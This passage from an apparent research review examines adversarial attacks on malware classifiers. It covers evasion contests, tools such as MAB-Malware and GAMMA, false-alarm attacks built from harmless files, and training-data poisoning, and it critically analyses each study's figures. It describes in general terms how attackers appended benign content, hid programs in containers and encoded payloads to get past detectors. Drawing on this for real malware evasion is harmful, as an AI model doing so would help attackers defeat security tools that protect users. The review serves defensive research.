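This is good evidence that added content matters more than small edits against these two classifiers, but weaker evidence about changes to malicious content in general. Only one of MAB-Malware's eight changes touches the malicious instructions, and in-place rewriting was also the weakest of the three attacks Lucas and colleagues compared on MalConv. MAB-Malware cannot pack a program or hide it inside another one. The experiment also did not compare harmless content with the same amount of random bytes, so it does not show how much the content's origin mattered.

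### Three commercial products

The results were different when Song and colleagues attacked the static scanners of three commercial antivirus products, which they call AV1, AV2 and AV3. They used 1,000 files because the products took much longer to scan each one. Depending on the product, 32% to 48% of the files evaded detection. Adding a one-byte section helped against all three products, so the number of sections seems to affect detection by each of them. Changing one character of a section's name was often enough against AV2. Changing a single byte in the file let 33 files evade AV1, 32 evade AV2 and 3 evade AV3.

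AV1 showed the reverse of the pattern for MalConv and the EMBER classifier. Large amounts of added content barely affected it, but one extra byte in the code section often did. Song and colleagues infer that AV1 relies mainly on signatures, while AV2 and AV3 also use machine learning. A fingerprint of the code section stays the same when an attacker adds content elsewhere but changes completely when one byte of the section changes. A learned classifier combines many properties, so one byte seldom matters, but a large addition can shift many of them.

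Another result supports the inference about signatures. Against AV2 and AV3, MAB-Malware did 8 to 9 percentage points better than random choices from the same set of changes. Against AV1, it ended up no better than random, so remembering useful content apparently didn't help there. This evidence is still indirect, because a monotone classifier, or one that ignores data outside the working parts of a program, would also withstand added content. The sensitivity to one byte is better evidence of signatures than the resistance to added content.

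Files that fooled one of the two research classifiers also fooled the other more than 80% of the time, although the two use different feature representations. By contrast, almost none of the optimised filler of Suciu and colleagues worked on a second network. Harmless content may exploit something that different classifiers all learn, whereas filler exploits the weights of one network. But the two research classifiers were also trained on the same public dataset, which could explain some of the agreement. Fewer than 7% of the files transferred between the research classifiers and the commercial products.

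Song and colleagues also altered 30 ransomware programs to get them past the static scanners and then ran them. AV1 and AV3 blocked them as they ran. AV2 let all 30 encrypt the test computer's files, although its online version detected every one.

### The 2019 evasion contest

Public contests avoid some weaknesses of laboratory studies, because the organisers choose the malware and run every altered file to check that it still works. The security company Endgame launched one in August 2019 with 50 malicious programs and three classifiers: MalConv, the non-negative MalConv and a decision-tree model trained on EMBER's measurements. Entrants could examine the classifiers, and scored a point each time an altered file got past one of them while leaving the same traces in a sandbox as the original. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues scored all 150 points and describe their attempts in *Shallow Security*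 (2019).

The first attempts only added data to the malware files. Random bytes got many files past MalConv, especially in amounts above a megabyte, but affected the decision-tree model least. Text copied from harmless programs worked better. Once a file contained more than 10,000 pieces of this text, all three classifiers missed a large share of the malware. The kind of data added therefore mattered a good deal for the decision-tree model.

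The amount of data may explain why random bytes succeeded against MalConv but had no effect in the experiment of Suciu and colleagues, who added 10,000 bytes. The successful attack added at least a hundred times as many. A megabyte of any data would also replace much of the padding that MalConv counts as slight evidence of malice.

Adding harmless text should not have worked on the non-negative MalConv, but the padding effect may explain part of its failure too. The files that Ceschin and colleagues finally submitted also placed the original program inside a new one, which moved its bytes to another position. This can change which bytes the network processes together, in which case the guarantee against additions no longer applies. The network's classification of one file changed from malware with 75% confidence to harmless with 99% confidence.

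Both raw-byte networks were poor detectors. Ceschin and colleagues scanned 448 programs and 2,422 program libraries from a new installation of Windows. MalConv flagged 71% of the programs and 56% of the libraries as malicious, and the non-negative version flagged 88% and 81%. The decision-tree model flagged none. A detector that flags most Windows programs and libraries is unusable, and raising its threshold would make evasion even easier. Song and colleagues attacked the MalConv and EMBER models from the same contest, so their 97.72% also comes from a network unfit for use.

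Changes to the malicious program itself gave mixed results. Replacing values in the file header with those of a harmless program got only six files past all three classifiers. Packing with UPX made evasion harder. In a separate test on malware from a public collection, the decision-tree model's detection rate rose from 67% to 88% when unpacked files were packed, and fell from 89% to 66% when Ceschin and colleagues unpacked files that were already packed. Detection by the two raw-byte networks changed by only a few percentage points. The decision-tree model also flagged harmless programs packed with UPX.

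The entry that scored 150 points combined both kinds of change. It evaded the decision-tree model, which was sensitive to unusual headers and sections, by hiding the original program inside one with an ordinary structure. It evaded the raw-byte networks by adding text and bytes from harmless programs. The changes generally made the files at least twice as large.

### The 2020 contest and its winning defence

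Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI ran the next contest in 2020 and let entrants submit classifiers as well as attacks. A classifier had to catch at least 90% of malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and return a verdict within five seconds. Attackers again had 50 malicious programs, but this time they saw only the classifiers' verdicts. They faced a baseline built on EMBER's features, a classifier by Ceschin and colleagues that relied heavily on the names of imported functions, and PEberus, which Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) describe in *Against All Odds*.

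PEberus flags a file if any one of its parts does. Some parts are simple rules that look for signs of added content, such as data in places that are normally empty, an unusually large amount of data at the end of the file, or duplicate sections. Four decision-tree models use different selections of EMBER's features, leaving out header values that are easy to change. One of them ignores readable text when it measures how often byte values occur, so that copied text has less influence. A monotone model counts short byte patterns instead of measuring their share of the file, which avoids the problem with proportions that Gimenez and colleagues describe. PEberus also checks files against signatures for known malware and a memory of files it has already flagged.

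The attack in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) shows how the three classifiers differed. The team first added only random bytes and text from harmless programs. Their final entry hid the original program inside another one, with further changes where they were needed to get past a classifier. The last column of the table covers all five attackers. Of the altered files that still worked and got past at least one classifier, it gives the share that got past each one.

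| Classifier | Passed with added content only | Passed in the final entry | Evasion rate for all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-based baseline | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 94% |
| Classifier by Ceschin and colleagues | 8 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 58% |
| PEberus | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 23% |

Hiding the malicious program inside a container was enough to evade the baseline but not the classifier of Ceschin and colleagues, which apparently recognised functions that such containers typically import. Packing the files to conceal these imports made the classifier more confident that they were malware. Adding benign content to the container, in the form of the same imports as a harmless Windows program, got every file past the classifier.

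PEberus is the clearest case in which changing the malicious content worked better than adding harmless content. Another attacker added harmless content with GAMMA's method and got no files past PEberus. Forging certificates worked for 18% of the files. Only Ceschin and colleagues got all 50 through, by encoding the hidden program so that its text and structure were unreadable. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that a system limited to static features has trouble with such encoding, and suggest also analyzing what the program does when it runs.

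The result suggests that defenders can do a lot about added content and much less about hidden content. However, it comes from 50 files and a handful of attackers. The contest also scored PEberus as a whole, so the result does not show how much the monotone model contributed or whether the simple rules alone would have stopped the additions. An attacker who knew the rules might also have evaded them. Few entrants seem to have attacked the learning method systematically. According to Quiring and colleagues, most relied on general malware expertise.

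Ceschin and colleagues then tried to repair their own classifier by retraining it with 594 altered files from the 2019 contest, correctly labelled as malicious. It went from detecting none of their new altered files to detecting all of them, but its false positive rate on programs from a new Windows installation rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. They explain that the altered files had the same features as harmless software, so the classifier learned to treat those features as signs of malware.

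This effect is surprisingly large, since the training data contained only 594 of these files among about 1.6 million others. The test probably exaggerates it, because Ceschin and colleagues had taken their harmless content in 2019 from a new Windows installation, so the clean test files were the kind that some of the altered malware imitated. Adversarial training reduced accuracy much less in the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, who used raw-byte networks and several other attacks.

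### Comparisons of ready-made attacks

Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, used five existing attack tools to alter the same 530 malicious programs and submitted the altered files to VirusTotal. Gym-malware, an older tool, mixes many kinds of change, including packing, renaming sections and adding bytes. The other four were two versions of GAMMA and two attacks that fill unused header bytes with optimised values. The table gives the average evasion rate over nine sets of antivirus results and the average change in file size.

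| Attack | What it changes | Average evasion rate | Average change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | A mixture | 44.11% | 149 KB smaller |
| GAMMA, new sections | Adds harmless content | 10.92% | 1,940 KB larger |
| GAMMA, end of file | Adds harmless content | 0.68% | 224 KB larger |
| Header bytes, larger area | Optimised filler | 1.27% | None |
| Header bytes, smaller area | Optimised filler | 1.21% | None |

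The table's four-to-one result in favour of mixed changes over added content comes from a comparison under very unequal conditions. The GAMMA and header attacks tuned their files to evade MalConv, while Gym-malware was trained against a decision-tree model, and the products may resemble one of these models more than the other. The two versions of GAMMA also added very different amounts of content. The average for new sections has a standard deviation of about 78 megabytes, so a few enormous files must have pulled it up. The advantage of new sections over content at the end of the file may also have little to do with the content, since Song and colleagues found that a nearly empty section helped against all three products they tested.

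*A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Dasgupta and Osman, 2021) tested three attacks on 306 malicious files against a version of MalConv trained on EMBER's data. Changing header bytes, which had almost no effect on commercial products, had the highest evasion rate and took the least time. GAMMA's evasion rate was close, but it was much slower, and adding optimised filler to the end of the file did worst. GAMMA worked on some files where the header attack failed, and the header attack worked on others where GAMMA failed. No method worked on a file that the network had rated as malware with 100% confidence.

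Spencer and Sun (2021), in *Dissecting Malware in the Wild*, separated the kinds of change more strictly by testing each one alone on the same 100 files, with 20 rounds of attack per file. Against MalConv, editing or enlarging the header again worked best. Adding content at the end or in new sections helped few files evade detection, and rewriting the code rarely lowered MalConv's malware score.

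The poor result for added content is surprising given the 97.72% that Song and colleagues reported, since both studies attacked a version of MalConv. One likely reason is that MAB-Malware could reuse successful content across 5,000 files, whereas Spencer and Sun tested only 100 because the tool took so long. They also drew their methods from two software packages that use different search procedures. Both studies found that rewriting did little against MalConv without a gradient to guide it, but their results for added content differ, and the ranking of the attacks changes again when the target is a commercial product.

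### Files that no longer work

A broken file may evade detection because it has lost the parts that made it dangerous. To measure this damage, Song and colleagues applied single changes to 50 malicious files and compared their behaviour in a sandbox before and after. Only 36.76% of the files altered with Gym-malware's version of the changes still behaved as before, compared with 96.44% for MAB-Malware's version.

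About 94% of Gym-malware's files still worked after it added data at the end, but fewer than 40% did after most of its other changes, and 23% did after it added or renamed a section. For these other changes, Gym-malware uses a software library that rebuilds much of the file and can overwrite parts that the program needs. Broken files therefore inflate the evasion rates of the changes that researchers want to compare with simple additions.

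This casts doubt on Gym-malware's lead in the comparison by Louthánová and colleagues. They discarded files that VirusTotal could not analyse, which would have removed some broken files but probably not most. As a rough illustration, if broken files evade detection as often as working ones, an evasion rate of 44% would mean that only about 16% of files both evade detection and still work. The true figure could be lower, because Gym-malware can apply up to ten changes to a file, whereas Song and colleagues tested one at a time. Adding sections also broke about one file in five in tests by Spencer and Sun, who attribute this to a software fault. A loss of that size would lower GAMMA's rate from 11% to about 9%, so Gym-malware would still be ahead, but its rate would be less than twice GAMMA's.

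Even adding data to the end of a file can damage the program, although Kolosnjaji and colleagues and the developers of GAMMA assumed that it could not. In the 2019 contest, Ceschin and colleagues found that some malware, including tools for controlling a computer remotely, did not work well after they appended data directly. A year later, they tried to add imported functions with the same library that Gym-malware uses, and the changes broke every malicious program. This is a reason for caution about the import experiment of Dautartas and colleagues, who did not report running their altered files.

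Sandbox tests for damage are uncertain because malware can behave differently from run to run, so some of the 4% of MAB-Malware's files that seemed broken may have worked normally. The contests are more trustworthy on this point than most of the comparisons, because an altered file earned a point only after it had reproduced the original's behaviour.

### How much the attacker has to know

The right change depends on the classifier's features. In *SoK*, a review of research on attacks against malware classifiers, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) concluded that knowing those features is critical to an attack's success. They advise defenders to keep their features secret or vary them at random, and they found no defence that works against every attack. Almost all the attacks they reviewed were meant to hide malware, and only one aimed to make a classifier useless, for example by causing many false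 alarms.

They also trained a model on 41 coded descriptions of attacks to predict which kind of robustness each attack would break. The defender's features ranked fourth in importance, behind the attacker's tactic and two other properties. This ranking is not strong evidence, because some kinds of robustness are defined by the tactic that breaks them. Many of the reviewed attacks also assumed knowledge of the features, so there are few cases without it for comparison.

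In the 2020 contest, Ceschin and colleagues knew that their own classifier looked at imported functions, so they could copy a suitable set to evade it. They had no such knowledge of PEberus. At one stage, 21 of their 50 files got past PEberus and 29 did not, although the files were almost identical except for the malware hidden inside. They guessed that PEberus was detecting something in the hidden program, so they encoded that program, and the remaining files got through. The whole attack took 741 submissions for 150 successes, fewer than five per success. Quiring and colleagues add that attackers tested their files on their own classifiers before submitting anything, which is easy when a defence uses a public feature set such as EMBER's.

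## The direct comparison of benign and malware adversarial examples

Almost every experiment described so far tried to hide malware, though the rewriting experiment of Salman and colleagues also altered harmless files. Kozák and Jureček made the comparison between the two their main subject. They adapted other researchers' tools for disguising malware to make harmless files look malicious, and tried both kinds of altered file in evasion and poisoning attacks. They conclude that benign adversarial examples are as successful as malware examples in evasion and have a "more decisive influence" in poisoning. Their figures support the first conclusion fairly well and the second only weakly.

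### Reversing a disguise tool

Most tools for disguising malware keep the alterations that lower the malware score a classifier gives a file. A researcher can reverse such a tool by starting with a harmless file and keeping the alterations that raise its score. Attacks that follow a network's gradient need an equally small change, because the gradient shows which byte values would raise the score as well as which would lower it.

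Evasion tools that insert copied material need a new source of material, as well as a new goal, to cause false alarms. GAMMA, for example, copies from harmless programs, but inactive material typical of malware would work better for that purpose.

This probably happened in an earlier study that preceded the comparison. In *Generation of Adversarial Malware and Benign Examples Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kozák, Jureček and Lórencz (2022) trained a program by trial and error to choose from nine types of change to Windows files, making at most ten changes per file. The program received only the classifier's verdicts. They used 5,000 malicious files and 1,592 harmless files from a new Windows installation and university computers. They allowed a type of change only if at least 45 of 50 harmless programs still started after it was applied. The table gives the best result for each type of target,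 as a share of the files that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

| Target | Altered malware judged harmless | Altered harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree model on EMBER's features | 68.64% | 3.45% |
| MalConv | 13.32% | 36.62% |
| Most easily misled of seven antivirus products | 47.09% | 14.29% |

Kozák and Jureček (2025) cite this study as showing that the false positive rates of the tree model and MalConv increased by 3.45% and 14.29%. The second number is a mistake, because it is the result for the antivirus product. Neither percentage is an increase in the false positive rate, since both leave out harmless files that the target had flagged from the start.

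That omission matters a lot for MalConv. The tree model's 3.45% matches 11 of the 319 harmless files that Kozák and colleagues set aside for testing, a fifth of their collection. Their three MalConv results, the highest of which is 36.62%, match 26, 21 and 19 files out of 71. If that reading is right, MalConv had already flagged the other 248 harmless files, or 78%, before anyone altered them. That share is close to the 71% that Ceschin and colleagues found for Windows programs in the 2019 evasion contest. The attack would then have raised the false positive rate from about 78% to about 86%, and the detector would have been nearly useless even before the attack.

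Kozák and colleagues conclude that causing false alarms is far harder than hiding malware, and attribute this to antivirus makers' efforts to avoid false alarms. The design of their tool may also explain the difference. Several of the nine changes it can make to a file add content from harmless software, or give the file the section names and imports common in such software. The paper lists no separate set of changes for harmless files, so the tool had to cause false alarms largely with changes designed to prevent detection.

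A later result supports this explanation. When Kozák and Jureček reversed MAB-Malware to make harmless files look malicious, a tree model using EMBER's features flagged 84.09% of them. The two studies may have used different versions or thresholds of the model, but the difference between 3% and 84% suggests that the tool was the main obstacle in 2022.

Kozák and colleagues also suggest that a company selling both antivirus software and other programs could alter its own harmless programs so that a rival's antivirus product blocks them. So even a developer of harmless programs may want a false alarm, contrary to what Fleshman and colleagues assumed.

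### Earlier tests in both directions

Kozák and Jureček say that, to their knowledge, the 2022 study was the first to propose benign adversarial examples. But in 2019, two teams that shared several members had already altered malware to be classified as benign and benign files to be classified as malware, though neither team made comparing the two its main question. Both teams worked on representations that the 2022 and 2025 studies did not cover.

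Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, studied programs for small connected devices such as cameras and voice assistants. Their neural network used 23 measurements of a program's control flow graph, such as the number of blocks and connections. They joined the graph of each malware program to that of a benign one, and vice versa, in a way meant to preserve the original program's behaviour. The table shows the results by size of the added graph.

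| Size of the added graph | Malware judged harmless | Harmless files judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (1 or 2 blocks) | 7.67% | 30.65% |
| Median (24 blocks for malware, 64 for harmless files) | 95.48% | 57.60% |
| Largest (455 blocks for malware, 367 for harmless files) | 100% | 88.04% |

With a median or large addition, it was easier to disguise malware than to make harmless files look malicious, even though the harmless files received a larger median addition. The evidence for harmless files is limited because the collection contained only 276 of them, compared with 2,281 malicious files. Abusnaina and colleagues report that, before the attack, the network missed 11.26% of malware and flagged 1.55% of harmless files, but these rates are incompatible with the 97.13% accuracy they also report. The numbers fit almost exactly if the two rates are swapped. In that case, the network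 was already flagging about one harmless file in nine, and some of the 30.65% in the first row would not be due to the attack.

Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues (2019) found the opposite pattern in *COPYCAT*. They attacked networks that take a program as a greyscale image, with each byte setting the brightness of one pixel. They attached a whole program of the opposite kind to the end of each file, where it would never run, which required no knowledge of the network. On Windows programs, up to 98.6% of the altered harmless files passed for malware, while at most 73.5% of the altered malware passed for harmless software. Their headline rate of 98.9% for malware also counts files that the network assigned to the wrong malware family, which would not help an attacker avoid detection.

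The Windows result is probably partly due to how the network classified files. It had nine categories for malware families and one for harmless software, so a harmless file counted as misclassified if it landed in any of the nine, while malware had to land in the harmless one. On programs for connected devices, where the network only had to tell malicious from harmless, the best rates were almost equal, at 95.65% for harmless files and 96.5% for malware.

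Harmless files needed much less added material than malware to be misclassified. Adding about half a megabyte of malware made the network misclassify 92.27% of harmless files, while adding a megabyte of harmless content made it misclassify only 67.5% of malware. The network might well be biased towards classifying files as malicious, because its data contained 2,899 malicious programs and 207 harmless ones. A second network with a different design misclassified altered harmless Windows files at similar rates, from 78% to 100%, but misclassified at most 42.3% of the altered malware.

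### Eight attacks on two classifiers

In a broader study than these, Kozák and Jureček (2025) took harmless programs from a clean installation of Windows 10 and malicious ones from VirusShare, a public malware collection, and confirmed the labels with VirusTotal. They ran eight combinations of tool and target in both directions and discarded files that a tool had left unchanged, usually because the target already misclassified them. This left 15,229 altered harmless files and 39,813 altered malicious ones. The tree model in the table was trained on EMBER's features.

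| Tool | Target | What the tool does | Altered harmless files flagged | Altered malware judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | Tree model | Learns which of several changes work | 84.09% | 74.77% |
| AMG, random version | Tree model | Picks among several changes at random | 30.34% | 36.12% |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | Learns which of several changes work | 65.00% | 90.99% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | Searches for effective copied content | 16.32% | 36.29% |
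| FGSM | MalConv | Calculates filler from the gradient | 30.96% | 42.16% |
| PartialDOS | MalConv | Optimises a small area of unused header bytes | 71.88% | 93.05% |
| FullDOS | MalConv | Optimises a larger area of unused header bytes | 97.64% | 56.02% |
| ExtendDOS | MalConv | Enlarges the header area and optimises it | 96.81% | 43.51% |

Benign examples had the higher success rate in three rows and malware examples in five. The eight rates average 61.6% for benign examples and 59.1% for malware examples. Weighting each altered file equally, instead of each tool, reverses the order, with 54% for benign examples and 57% for malware. The claim that benign examples are about as successful is therefore fair for the averages, although the two rates for a single tool can differ by more than 50 percentage points.

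Some of the largest gaps probably have little to do with whether the files are harmless or malicious. FullDOS can change everything PartialDOS can and more, so with an equally good search it should mislead the classifier at least as often. It did for harmless files, but for malware its rate was 37 points lower than PartialDOS's. Either its search worked badly on malware or the two tools were tested on different kinds of files, since FullDOS produced 2,035 altered malicious files and PartialDOS 3,065. Anyone who wanted to hide malware would use PartialDOS, whose 93.05% success rate on malware is close to the 97.64% that FullDOS reached on harmless files.

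An attacker can choose the best tool for each purpose, so the best evasion rates are more informative than the averages. Against MalConv, the best rates were 97.64% for benign files and 93.05% for malware. Against the tree model, they were 84.09% and 74.77%. The rates for benign files are slightly higher on both classifiers, but only two tools were tested against the tree model, and one of them, a version of AMG, chose its changes at random. That version succeeded with 36.12% of malicious files, while Košťál and Jureček report that a trained version evaded an EMBER classifier with 53.84% in its developers' tests.

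The high rates against MalConv may partly reflect the network's tendency to flag harmless software. Kozák and Jureček kept each tool's default target, and the default MalConv in MAB-Malware is the contest version that flagged most Windows programs. If the MalConv behind the other tools behaved similarly, the harmless files it still passed may have been close to its threshold, so a small change would have been enough to get them flagged. The tree model is a better test because the contest's version flagged none of those programs, so the 84.09% is the strongest evidence in the study that someone can turn harmless files into false alarms.

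None of the experiments that tested both benign and malware adversarial examples included a monotone classifier, so the inference that such classifiers do not prevent deliberate false alarms remains untested.

### Antivirus products

When Kozák and colleagues submitted their altered benign files to seven antivirus products, the files made for MalConv misled one product 14.29% of the time and never misled the other six. The files made for the tree model misled one product 6.25% of the time and two others less than 0.5% of the time. By contrast, altered malware sometimes got past each of the seven products.

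*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered malware to pass as harmless and harmless files to be flagged as malicious, targeting 13 antivirus products instead of a learned classifier. On average, 90.96% of the altered malware got past a product. The attack with harmless files worked on ten of the products, which flagged 85.96% of the altered files on average. If the other three count as zero, the average for all 13 is about 66%, so hiding malware was easier than getting harmless files flagged when each product is considered separately.

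They then submitted 30 altered files of each kind to VirusTotal. The average number of products that flagged a harmless file rose from 0 to 25.90, while the average for malware fell from 52.40 to 29.43. The two shifts are similar in size, but only the first would change how the average file is labelled under a common rule. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers commonly treat a file as malware if about ten or more products flag it, so the average altered file of either kind would count as malicious. When a rule requires only a minority of products to flag a file, it is easier to get a harmless file labelled malicious than to get malware past the rule. EMBER's stricter rule, which requires more than 40 detections for malware and none for harmless files, would exclude both from the dataset.

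These results were much stronger than those of 2022, probably because the attack targeted patterns in the products' signatures instead of the broad statistics that research classifiers use. The VirusTotal test covered only 60 files, and Yang and colleagues made the altered files mainly for use as training data, which does not have to run. The result is therefore better evidence that someone can corrupt labels than that someone can make two dozen products flag a working harmless program.

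### Poisoning with one tool at a time

For the poisoning experiments, Kozák and Jureček reused the files from the evasion test. They trained tree models on EMBER's features with different shares of altered files in the training data, then measured detection on EMBER's 200,000 test files, half of them malicious. They aimed to make the model worse in general, without targeting any particular file.

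The experiment with one tool at a time used 2,000 training files, 1,000 of each class. Contamination ranged from 0% to 100%, where 100% meant that altered files had replaced one whole class. 10% contamination therefore means about 100 altered files, or 5% of the training data, although the paper's formula defines contamination as a share of the whole set. With no altered files, the model detected 62.44% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the detection rate at 10% contamination, where a lower rate means more damage.

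| Tool and original target | Altered harmless files in training data | Altered malware in training data |
|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware, tree model | 61.87% | 60.39% |
| AMG, tree model | 62.46% | 61.66% |
| MAB-Malware, MalConv | 62.93% | 61.50% |
| GAMMA, MalConv | 60.92% | 63.84% |
| FGSM, MalConv | 60.49% | 59.84% |
| PartialDOS, MalConv | 60.64% | 61.40% |
| FullDOS, MalConv | 59.58% | 62.44% |
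| ExtendDOS, MalConv | 63.70% | 61.64% |

Altered harmless files did more damage than altered malware with three tools and less with five. The average detection rates are practically identical, at 61.57% and 61.59%, and Kozák and Jureček find no significant difference. Neither kind did much damage. Detection fell by less than one percentage point on average, and in four of the sixteen cases the model detected more malware than it had without any altered files.

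Success in evasion did not predict damage in poisoning. MalConv flagged almost all of ExtendDOS's harmless files, but the detection rate was slightly higher after they were added to the training data. GAMMA's harmless files had the lowest evasion rate, yet they did more damage than most. One reason is that six of the eight sets were made to mislead MalConv, while the victim was a tree model that uses different properties of a file. Optimising a few unused header bytes changes little in EMBER's list of measurements, so the tree model's input for an altered harmless program is almost the same as for the original.

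Adversarial files made for one model often fail against another, as in Salman and colleagues' experiment, although MAB-Malware's files transferred well between MalConv and an EMBER classifier. Altering a file can even raise the second model's maliciousness score. In one of Košťál and Jureček's collections, an EMBER classifier missed 3,001 malicious files in their original form but detected the altered versions. All but one of those versions came from Pesidious, which they ran against a different model.

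Many of the altered files in the comparison were also not true adversarial examples. Kozák and Jureček removed files that the tools had left unchanged, but apparently kept those that the tools had altered without success. By the evasion rates above, about 46% of the altered harmless files and 43% of the altered malware failed to mislead even the classifier they were made for.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. PartialDOS, FullDOS and ExtendDOS all work mainly on the header, so their altered harmless files should look much alike to the tree model. The detection rates after training on them were 60.64%, 59.58% and 63.70%, a spread of about four points, while the largest difference between the two columns is 2.92 points. Some of the spread may reflect real differences, since ExtendDOS also makes files longer. But with 2,000 training files, the choice of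 files can easily shift the result by a point or two, and Kozák and Jureček report neither repeated runs nor margins of error.

The paper's stated limitations include the model's weak initial detection rate, which is far below the 98.2% of Anderson and Roth's classifier. A model that misses more than a third of malware has learned only a rough distinction between the classes, and any effect of 100 altered files is hard to separate from the effects of having so little data.

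### Poisoning with all tools combined

The claim of a more decisive influence rests on the next experiment, in which Kozák and Jureček pooled the files from all eight tools and increased the training set to 30,000 files. They compared training sets containing altered harmless files, altered malware, or a mixture. The table gives the detection rates at 10% contamination, or about 1,500 altered files on the same scale.

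| False positive rate | Altered harmless files | Altered malware | Mixture | Harmless files' extra damage compared with malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.88% | 86.07% | 86.43% | 2.19 points |
| 2% | 89.42% | 90.58% | 90.92% | 1.16 points |
| 3% | 91.80% | 92.79% | 92.77% | 0.99 points |
| 4% | 92.96% | 93.92% | 93.81% | 0.96 points |
| 5% | 93.41% | 94.81% | 94.67% | 1.40 points |

Altered harmless files did more damage than altered malicious files at every false positive rate. At a 1% rate, they caused the classifier to miss about 2,190 more of the 100,000 malicious files in the test set. Kozák and Jureček add that altered harmless files did more harm as contamination increased. The result is consistent and comes from a better model than the one in the first experiment.

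The difference is still too small to call decisive. The five rows show the same trained models at different thresholds, so they are not independent confirmations. The test set is large enough that chance in the choice of test files matters little, but again there were no repeated runs to show how much the results would change with different training files. In the first experiment, differences of this size appeared in both directions.

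The mixture's results are also hard to reconcile with a strong effect of altered harmless files. If damage grew in proportion to their number, the mixture's detection rate should fall between those for altered malware and altered harmless files. With equal parts, it would be about 85% at a 1% false positive rate. The measured rate was 86.43%, the highest of the three, and at the other false positive rates the mixture stayed within 0.35 points of altered malware. Damage may appear only above a certain number of altered harmless files, or the mixture may have been mostly malware. Random variation of about a point would explain the results just as well.

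### What the altered files replaced

Any damage that did occur may have come from the source of the altered harmless files rather than from the alterations. These files all came from one clean installation of Windows, and they replaced genuine harmless files from EMBER, which come from many sources. As contamination increased, the model was therefore trained on fewer kinds of harmless software, and would be more likely to mislabel the varied harmless files in the test set as malware. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold would have to rise, and the model would miss more malware. Raff and colleagues had warned of this problem with Windows files.

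This problem would affect altered malware less, since VirusShare collects malicious files of many kinds. The pool of altered malware was also larger, with most tools producing about 1,300 to 1,600 altered harmless files, compared with 5,000 or more malicious ones in most cases. Since all eight tools worked on the same harmless programs, the combined harmless set probably contained several versions of many of them. This narrow selection could partly or wholly explain why altered harmless files did more damage.

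Kozák and Jureček do not report a control that separates the effect of the alterations from the effect of the files' source. Such a control would add the same Windows programs to the training data unaltered, do the same with the original malware, and compare the detection rates with those for the altered versions. The researchers deliberately filled the rest of the training set with EMBER's files instead of the originals of the altered files, to represent an attacker who does not know what the training data already contain. This is a reasonable model of an attacker, but it mixes the two effects.

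### Altered files with true labels

The account of the poisoning experiments does not mention changing labels, so altered malware was presumably labelled as malware in the training data and altered harmless files as benign. If so, the attacker added unusual but correctly labelled files, which is the same procedure as adversarial training and usually has some benefit. Košťál and Jureček, for instance, made a classifier harder to evade by adding correctly labelled altered malware to its training data, while mislabelled altered malware made it easier to evade.

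Correctly labelled training files can still reduce detection of ordinary malware. When a classifier is trained on harmless files with features typical of malware, it gives those features less weight, so real malware that shares them gets a lower score. Training on altered malware can instead raise the scores of harmless files. After Ceschin and colleagues retrained their classifier on such malware, it began to flag ordinary Windows programs. The operator then has to raise the detection threshold, which lets more malware through.

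Both mechanisms lower the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, the only damage Kozák and Jureček measured. They tested the retrained models on ordinary files and did not report whether the models had become better at recognising altered ones. Losing two points of detection on ordinary malware might be worthwhile for a defender if the model resisted most disguised malware. The experiment does not show whether the altered files harmed the model overall or only changed which mistakes it made.

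True labels also do not fit the most worrying version of the attack, in which altered files mislead the antivirus products that supply the labels. Yang and colleagues tested this case with eight classifiers. At the highest level of poisoning, with labels from 13 products, the classifiers misjudged 96.66% of the malicious programs and 87.50% of the harmless programs that the attack targeted. The attack worked better on the malicious programs, and it succeeded far more clearly than in the 2025 study, though its goal was to get 60 chosen files misjudged rather than to lower detection in general.

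## Poisoning experiments and the role of the training label

Malware and harmless software both change over time, which researchers call concept drift, so a classifier that gets no new training files slowly becomes less accurate. Security companies therefore retrain their classifiers regularly, and each retraining gives an attacker a chance to add files to the training data. The attacker can usually choose the file but not its label, and the label largely determines whether the file harms or improves the classifier.

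### Where the files and labels come from

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how companies usually gather training data. A good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is hard to cover because it includes in-house programs, many versions of popular programs and the output of many different compilers. Companies therefore buy files from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file. They take the labels from the verdicts of the platform's antivirus products, then add smaller collections they have checked themselves.

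Files can also arrive from customers' computers, because many antivirus programs send unfamiliar files to their makers for closer analysis (D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2023, *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*). Attackers know about the public platforms. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, presumably to test them and not to poison anyone's data.

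Human experts label only a small share of the files. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an expert has to take a program apart by hand or run it at length in a sandbox, and neither is practical for large numbers of files. One solution is active learning, in which experts label only the new files that seem most informative. Another, used in *ADAPT* (2025), is to let the current model label new files. The paper warns that poisoned files could then reinforce the model's mistakes, so that it keeps missing the same malware or raising the same false alarms.

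In all these arrangements, the label depends on how the file looks to a product, a model or an expert. To get a false label, an attacker has to fool the labeler or have inside access. D'Onghia and colleagues mention a dishonest employee with access to the training data, and a competitor that sells its detection engine to other antivirus companies.

### How one file can have opposite effects

The effect of training on a password stealer that contains text copied from an office program depends on the file's label. If the label is "malicious", the learning algorithm gives office text less weight as a sign of safety because the text appears in a malware example, and later malware with the same disguise becomes easier to catch. If the label is "benign", the algorithm can give office text more weight as a sign of safety or give the file's suspicious traits less weight as signs of malice. Either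 change makes the next disguised file harder to catch.

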